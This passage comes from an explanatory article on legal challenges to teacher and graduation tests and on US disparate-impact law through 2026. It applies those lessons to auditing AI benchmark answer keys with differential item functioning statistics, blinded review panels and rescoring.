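Thompson counted only first attempts because he considered each initial failure an injury that a later pass didn't undo. The gaps were so large that every formula he tried gave the same result.

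The school board argued that the test measured the minimum knowledge a teacher needs. Under the *Wards Cove* rule then in force, Richardson had to prove that this had no basis in fact. Her strongest evidence was the history of the test's development. A private company had one year to produce 36 exams, and no state official overseeing it had any expertise in testing. Thompson found several serious errors in how the company chose the content:

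- It asked about 3,000 teachers which test objectives they used in their work, but told them to resolve doubts in favor of relevance. It then ignored the responses of those who said they hadn't used an objective.
- It changed or added questions without the approval of the teachers' committees that were supposed to review them. This affected as many as 20 of the 120 questions on an exam.
- It kept many questions that the required number of reviewers had rated invalid.
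- It never asked educators whether the questions themselves were relevant to the job.

The passing marks were even worse. Reviewers judged whether a minimally competent teacher should be able to answer each question, but the company discarded the judgments of anyone who had called the question inaccurate, ambiguous or biased. None of the more than 500 people who first took the core exam would have passed under its original passing mark. The company changed its formula without consulting any Alabama educators, but 78% would still have failed. The state then lowered the marks until the pass rate was politically acceptable.

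Thompson wrote that courts should call a test invalid only if it "falls so far below acceptable and reasonable minimum standards" that nobody could reasonably think it serves its purpose. The passing marks clearly met this description. The case against the content is less clear-cut, because an exam with 20 unreviewed questions may still have 100 good ones, and Thompson relied on the errors' combined effect. An appeals court upheld his decision in 1991.

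The company had also never checked whether the questions differed in difficulty by race. Thompson mentioned this when recounting the test's history but didn't include it among the errors that made the exams invalid. A DIF analysis that flagged no items probably wouldn't have changed his ruling, because it couldn't have shown that the questions were relevant to teaching or that the passing marks made sense.

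The company had revised ten of the exams in 1983, replacing or changing about half the questions. Thompson held that the other half remained as invalid as before, and that nobody had independently checked the new ones.

### Whether schools taught the material

In the late 1970s Florida decided to require students to pass a functional literacy test to receive a high school diploma. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court held that such a test could be fundamentally unfair if it covered material that schools hadn't taught. It also held that the state couldn't use the test to perpetuate the effects of past discrimination. The state then collected evidence from teachers, districts, students and school visits that schools were teaching the tested skills. The courts accepted this evidence, and in 1984 the appeals court allowed Florida to withhold diplomas from students who failed.

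Texas faced a similar challenge to its graduation test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). In October 1991, 67% of Black, 59% of Hispanic and 31% of white tenth graders failed. Judge Edward Prado of the federal district court in San Antonio decided the case, *GI Forum Image De Tejas v. Texas Educ. Agency*, in 2000. The plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on a regulation under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money.

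The plaintiffs also objected to how Texas chose the items. Teachers and other experts reviewed whether each question was relevant and clear, had a correct answer key and covered material that schools had taught. After a field test, a committee saw the results by ethnic group. It could remove questions that a disproportionate number of minority students missed, or keep them if they fairly measured the curriculum and contained no offensive language. The developers also used item-total correlations, and the plaintiffs argued, as Shapiro and colleagues had, that this favors items on which minority students do worse.

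Prado found a significant disparate impact. By the end of high school, the overall pass rates for the classes of 1996 to 1998 satisfied the four-fifths rule, because students had at least eight chances to pass, but the differences between groups were still statistically significant. He upheld the test anyway because, in his view, it measured the skills Texas required, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that another approach would serve the state's goals as well.

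The burden of proof helped Texas because Prado applied the *Wards Cove* rule, under which the state only had to produce evidence that the test served a legitimate educational goal. The state's defense also relied heavily on its documented three-year process for developing the test, according to *The Texas Model for Content and Curricular Validity* (2000). In *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency*, Schafer (2000) concluded from the case that a state may use items with different pass rates for different groups if it has sound educational reasons.

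Prado's finding that all students had an equal opportunity to learn the material is the weakest part of the ruling. He based it largely on the close link between the test and the mandatory state curriculum. But a curriculum doesn't prove that schools taught the material, and Prado accepted that minority students were more likely to have uncertified teachers. Florida's evidence was more direct because it came from classrooms.

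### Teacher tests in California and New York

California required teachers to pass the California Basic Educational Skills Test, which covers reading, writing and mathematics. In *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California*, the courts found that the test had a disparate impact but was valid. The state's evidence included studies in which educators judged whether the tested skills were relevant to their work, and a later analysis of what the jobs involved. In 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that these methods were professionally acceptable, that basic skills are important to the work, and that the passing marks were reasonable.

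New York's evidence was much weaker. From 1993 to 2012, New York City required new teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST), which the state used for certification. Judge Kimba Wood of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in 2012 that the first version was discriminatory, and ruled the same about the second in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2015). K-12 Dive reports that 75% of white candidates passed the second version, compared with just over 50% of Black and Latino candidates.

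The problem was that the developers started by assuming every teacher should have to demonstrate an understanding of the liberal arts and sciences. They never worked out which parts a competent teacher needs, or in how much depth. The test would have been invalid for this purpose even if every question had a correct key and no DIF.

Two months later Wood upheld the next test, the Academic Literacy Skills Test. Courthouse News reports that the plaintiffs had made the same argument against it as against the LAST. The developers had worked from official standards for what teachers must know and be able to do, and Wood accepted the standards as a description of the job.

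### The law at the end of 2026

An employer can't correct a test's effect by adding points to one group's scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different passing marks, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A second score for Black test takers, which Freedle proposed for the SAT, would probably be illegal on an employment test. Accepting both "first floor" and "ground floor" from everyone would not be illegal, because everyone would be scored the same way.

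Employers also can't freely discard a test after seeing the results. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and that it lacked such evidence.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then stopped its disparate-impact investigations, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* recounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, and Ogletree Deakins lists four other departments that did the same. Students have been unable to bring the kind of Title VI claim that Prado heard since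 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs can't sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, courts should presume that aptitude tests are related to the job, and employers need only a rational reason for using them. Disparate impact would then serve only to detect likely intentional discrimination. The office relied partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of part of the Voting Rights Act.

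Former EEOC and Labor Department leaders objected, pointing out that the opinion depends heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. *Griggs* is an even bigger problem for the opinion, because the Supreme Court held Duke Power liable despite a finding that the company hadn't intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was controversial and that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court didn't give it as the reason for its decision.

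The DOJ opinion doesn't change Title VII. Workers can still sue, and courts must still follow Supreme Court precedent, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green describes it as binding only on the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) treats it as binding on all federal agencies.

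Agencies have acted on it in several ways:

- The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules from July 31, 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed tests, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The EEOC planned to rescind its own version of the Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. It hadn't issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan.
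- In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' annual reports on the makeup of their workforces. In October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.

In June, however, the White House extended the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Ogletree Deakins also warns employers that the statistics once used to show disparate impact can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

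The courts have been less active. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that the Court declined in January 2026 to hear a housing case involving disparate impact. Declining a case sets no precedent, and the three steps remain the law until the Court takes up disparate impact under Title VII.

### What carries over to benchmarks

None of these rulings binds the developer of an AI benchmark. Title VII protects people, so it doesn't cover a language model that loses points because of a skewed answer key. In the Alabama and New York cases, the courts held the employers that used the tests liable, not the companies that wrote them. If an employer used a language model to screen applicants, a rejected applicant could challenge the screening, but the model's benchmark scores would at most be evidence in that case.

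Some of the courts' concerns also make little sense for models. Florida had to show that its schools taught the material because a student could otherwise be denied a diploma for not knowing things she was never taught. A benchmark can fairly include material that a model never learned, since buyers want to know what the model can't do. A skewed answer key harms people who choose a model by its score and developers whose models rank too low.

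The courts' standard of proof is more useful. When groups scored differently, the test user had to justify the test by connecting its content to a stated purpose, but the difference alone didn't prove that the test was invalid. A developer who copies answer keys from one country's licensing exam and presents the result as a test of medical knowledge in general has made the same mistake as the developers of the LAST. The developer would have to explain why that country's answers suit the broader purpose. The Alabama case also shows that expert review counts for little if the developer overrides the experts and keeps no record of why.

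The third step applies almost directly to benchmarks. If a developer could state the convention a question relies on, or accept two answers, and still measure the construct equally well, they have little reason to keep the original version.

The courts' deference to test developers should not carry over to AI benchmarks. Thompson was reluctant to overrule testing experts, and overturning a state's exam affects thousands of people. A benchmark developer can easily correct an answer key or drop an item, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a change.

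US rules on federal purchases of language models come closest to legally requiring evidence about perspective. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing evaluations or other documentation, such as system prompts or specifications. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires basic documentation and lets agencies request more, including evaluation results. Neither document sets a passing score or requires anyone to check a benchmark's answer keys. A vendor could therefore offer a high score on a neutrality benchmark as evidence even if the benchmark's answer keys favored one side.

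## Steps for auditing an AI benchmark

A developer or an outside researcher can check a benchmark's answer keys by combining DIF statistics with a review panel. These steps suit a benchmark whose keys may follow one country's practice or one school of thought:

1. Write down what the benchmark should measure and which groups to compare. An auditor who does this after seeing the results can pick whatever makes the keys look fair or unfair.
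2. Collect every respondent's answer to every item, including which wrong option they chose. Wrong answers are the best clue to whether a group follows a rival convention or just knows less.
3. Choose anchor items whose answers nobody disputes, and match respondents on those. Otherwise the suspected keys help decide who counts as able.
4. Run two DIF methods, then run them again on placebo groups, which have no real reason to differ. The second method can detect DIF that the first misses, and the placebo groups reveal how many flags come from chance and from related models.
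5. Give a panel the flagged items mixed with unflagged ones, without saying which are which. Reviewers who know that an item has DIF tend to find a reason for it.
6. Decide what to do with each item. Different faults need different remedies, and dropping the item is often the worst one.
7. Rescore the models. Only this tells the auditor whether the disputed keys affected the ranking.
8. Publish the old and new scores, the decisions and the reasons. Other people can then check the decisions and reverse any they disagree with.

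### Setting up the comparison

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every benchmark score assumes some idea of what capability is, which developers usually leave unstated. They propose an Evaluation Card where researchers record and justify such assumptions. An audit could start from a card like this. For example, *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models against current Australian clinical policy, so an answer key that follows that policy is correct there but might be skewed in a test of medicine in general.

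All the answers should come from the same evaluation software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Llama model that scored 63.7 on MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another. If two model families were run with different programs, the difference in software could easily produce DIF.

The auditor should also test the scoring program before suspecting the answer keys. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of 96 legal questions on which the scorer accepted only eight or nine of each model's answers. Once corrected, the scorer accepted between 87 and 91 of the same answers, using the same keys. In *AusClinBench*, eleven items had free-text keys, and exact matching would mark a correct answer wrong if its wording differed from the key's.

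More anchors make the matching more accurate. If 20 anchors give a matching score with a reliability of 0.70, 60 similar ones give about 0.88. For groups one standard deviation apart, the difference in ability that remains after matching falls from 0.30 to about 0.13 standard deviations.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) show in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* how much can depend on the matching. They fixed the groups in advance and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench items. To set the cutoffs, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF. With a separate 5% cutoff for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 94 items, when chance alone would produce about 20. It flagged 13 with a stricter cutoff, which even the most extreme item in a DIF-free dataset would exceed only 5% of the time.

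They then matched the models separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, and only one of the 13 strict flags remained. Most of the flags therefore probably came from matching on a score that mixed different abilities. But as Stewart and colleagues point out, the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

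The simulations treat the models as independent, so an audit also needs placebo groups. The auditor should assign whole model families to these groups at random, so related models stay together as they do in the real comparison. On 500 items, a 5% test should flag about 25 in a placebo comparison. If it flags 60, the p-values are too small, and the auditor should make the cutoff stricter until the placebo comparisons flag about 25.

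### How many flags to expect

Suppose 30 of the 500 items have DIF, and a test at the 5% significance level detects 80% of them. The auditor can expect 24 correct flags, plus 23.5 false flags from the other 470 items, so about half of the flagged items do not have DIF.

A detection rate of 80% is also somewhat optimistic. The simulations in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* had average detection rates from 56% to 81%. On ACT's real tests, about 6% of new items were flagged for gender and 6% for race or ethnicity, so most of those flags could be false. ACT's expert panels almost never found a reason why a flagged item might be biased.

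A minimum effect size or a correction for multiple testing can shorten the list of flagged items. The table assumes that all 30 affected items have a true D-DIF of 1.5 in absolute value, the lower boundary of ETS's category C. Detecting 80% of them takes roughly 150 to 200 independent respondents per group.

| Rule for flagging | True flags | False flags | True flags, four times the sample | False flags, four times the sample |
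|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 24 | 23.5 | 30 | 23.5 |
| 5% test and D-DIF of at least 1.0 | 24 | 23.5 | 29 | 0.1 |
| 5% test and D-DIF of at least 1.5 | 15 | 2.4 | 15 | 0 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 20% limit | 17 | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% limit | 9 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.5 |

Requiring a D-DIF of at least 1.0 doesn't change which items are flagged in the smaller sample, because no estimate below about 1.05 is significant. With four times as many respondents, the same minimum removes nearly all the false flags, but also one true flag.

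To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. For 500 items and a 5% limit on the expected share of false flags, the tenth smallest has to be below 5% × 10/500, or 0.1%. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then flags the item it belongs to and every item ranked before it. *Controlling Type 1 Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* (Kim, 2010) tested this correction and two stricter ones in simulations, and all three controlled false positives for four DIF methods, including Mantel-Haenszel.

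Because a panel will read the flagged items, I would use the 20% limit rather than the 5% limit. It finds 17 of the 30 affected items instead of nine, and the panel reads only about four more sound items. The 5% limit would be sensible if the auditor planned to delete every flagged item.

It is better to send the panel any item that either method flags after correction. ACT's researchers suggest concentrating on items that more than one method flags. If the two methods made independent mistakes, only about one of the 470 sound items would get both flags, but both methods use the same answers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Mantel-Haenszel can also miss items on which the direction of the DIF reverses, and requiring both flags would exclude the ones it misses.

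### What the unflagged items are for

Suppose the auditor sends the panel 47 flagged items and 47 unflagged ones picked at random. The reviewers answer each item before seeing its key, then object to 20 of the flagged keys and three of the unflagged ones. The flags were clearly useful, but three in 47 would mean about 29 faulty keys among all 453 unflagged items, more than the 20 found among the flagged ones. Some of these could be keys that follow a convention shared by every group in the analysis. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three objections, so the next step would be to review more unflagged items.

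In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) used a blinded panel to audit a bioengineering benchmark. From its 380 multiple-choice questions, they selected the 40 on which models had done best or worst. Experts from other research groups reviewed these without knowing which ones models had done well on, and flagged 21 for revision or removal. The team then recomputed the scores on the remaining 359. Because the panel saw only questions with very high or very low scores, the result doesn't show how many of the other 340 have similar faults.

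### Choosing a remedy

| What the panel finds | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sound key, including a true answer that many people in a group reject | Keep the item | Human evolution |
| A plain error | Correct the key | The apples that add up to 240, not 150 |
| More than one right answer to the question as written | Accept several answers | "First floor" and "ground floor" |
| An answer that depends on a country or tradition | Name the jurisdiction or tradition in the question | The first-choice treatment for a herniated disc |
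| A value judgment, or knowledge of one culture, that some users want to test | Report separately | Moral judgments by American standards |
| No defensible answer, or no connection to the construct | Drop the item | Which of two pictured people is "prettier" |

Correcting an answer key requires someone to work out the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high school statistics exam. The other questions it checked were very hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models weren't given.

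Accepting several answers is easy, but it makes a lucky guess more likely. On a four-option item, accepting two answers raises the chance from 25% to 50%. Naming the tradition in the question avoids this and usually improves the question, although the models then have to answer it again.

People should check any rewritten items for new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which language models revised TruthfulQA questions. The share of questions in which an automatic checker found at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

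Global MMLU Lite already labels its questions as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic, according to *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), so scores on the two parts can be reported separately. If models ranked differently on the two parts, that wouldn't prove that any answer key is skewed, since models also differ in ordinary strengths. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), for example, 29.5% of model pairs switched order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

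The panel will find no fault in many of the flagged items. ACT may keep such an item if its DIF is slight to moderate and its other statistics are acceptable, but it excludes items with larger DIF even when nobody can explain it. ACT can follow that rule because it writes thousands of new items. A benchmark developer should usually keep an item with unexplained DIF, list it publicly and collect more answers to it, because deleting it could remove evidence of a real difference in skill.

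### How rescoring can reverse a ranking

Model X answers 400 of 500 items correctly (80.0%) and model Y answers 402 (80.4%). The panel drops 20 items, of which X had answered 5 correctly and Y had answered 15.

| | Original score | Score without the 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 395 of 480 (82.3%) |
| Model Y | 402 of 500 (80.4%) | 387 of 480 (80.6%) |

X is now ahead. Zheng and Yang found many such reversals between models with similar scores. But neither Y's earlier lead nor X's new one is secure. Suppose X alone answers 34 of the 480 remaining items correctly and Y alone answers 26. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

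Instead of dropping the 20 items, the developer could accept a second answer on them, which would give different scores. Suppose X had given that answer on 12 of its 15 misses and Y on two of its five. X would then have 412 of 500 (82.4%) and Y 404 (80.8%). X is ahead, as it is when the items are dropped, but the benchmark still covers all its topics.

The developer should publish both the original and the revised scores because the revised ones depend on the panel's judgment. A reader who thinks the 20 answer keys were correct can use the original ranking, and anyone can see that the order of X and Y depends on those items. The original scores also remain comparable with older results.

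Rescoring often changes scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports original and corrected scores for part of ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition benchmark. Accepting additional correct labels raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. The original and corrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.90 on a sample from the benchmark. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, a correction reduced the gap between a Haiku model and a Gemma model from 14 to four cases out of 300 without changing their order.

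Some models lose points for a good reason. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the answer keys their method identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on the benchmark's answers, or tuned it too closely to public benchmarks.

Rescoring can also favor a model unfairly. If X's own answers helped flag the items, some were flagged because X happened to miss them, and dropping those items removes X's unlucky misses while keeping its lucky correct answers. The auditor can avoid this by flagging items with one set of models and rescoring another, as Zheng and Yang did. They also warn that a set of low-DIF items isn't necessarily a better test, and that their results don't justify removing any items.

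### Costs and misuse

Groups of models are usually too small to detect bias in a single item unless the bias is very large. Even if half the models in each group pass the item, comparing 21 models with 11 gives D-DIF a standard error of about 1.75. The item would then need a D-DIF of about 3.4 to be significant, more than twice the category C boundary.

Related models make this worse. Ten families can form two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that compares the real grouping with all the others can't produce a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.8%. With 500 items and a 5% Benjamini-Hochberg limit, the test would flag nothing unless about 80 items reached that minimum. An auditor with few families can use the models' answers to choose items for the panel, but needs people from the relevant traditions to establish that a disagreement is real.

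An auditor can also keep trying groups until one comparison produces the desired conclusion. If a benchmark has no DIF and each comparison has a 5% chance of flagging something, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one flag. Registering the groups in advance prevents this, but the planned comparison may be impossible. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) registered a DIF comparison between models released before and after each of ten benchmarks, but seven of the benchmarks had no earlier models to compare. A substitute comparison by calendar year flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could test. Reporting both designs, as the paper did, lets readers see which one was planned first.

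The most harmful mistake would be to delete items whose correct answers are unpopular. An organized group could produce DIF on any item by rejecting its key, so the panel should never drop an item merely because people disagree about it. The developer should publish every deletion with its reason and subject, so that readers will notice if most of the deleted items concern evolution or vaccines and the benchmark no longer tests those topics.

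Developers may train models on published items and answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that open data also helps developers filter test questions out of training data and helps outsiders detect cheating. It suggests holding some items back, verifying who gets access, or releasing the data after a delay. An analyst can run a DIF analysis with item numbers, group labels and chosen options, without the text of the questions, so only the panel has to see confidential items.

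### Where to find data and software

Two public collections could supply model answers. OpenEval, from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so none has 200 models in each of two groups. Every Eval Ever is broader, with results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks as of May 2026. It has converters for output from three common evaluation programs, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI.

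Item-level answers are optional in Every Eval Ever, and many records omit the test conditions. On average across its 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. An auditor may have to rerun the models to be sure the conditions match.

The software is free. Zheng and Yang have published their code with a worked example of how to apply it to other benchmarks, and Stewart and colleagues provide a notebook that downloads the HarmBench results and repeats their analysis. For a basic Mantel-Haenszel test, the course tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* uses `mantelhaen.test()`, a function in the statistics program R. By default, the group whose label comes first alphabetically becomes the focal group. If the labels are "American" and "British", the focal group is the Americans, even if the auditor suspects that the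 keys disadvantage the British.
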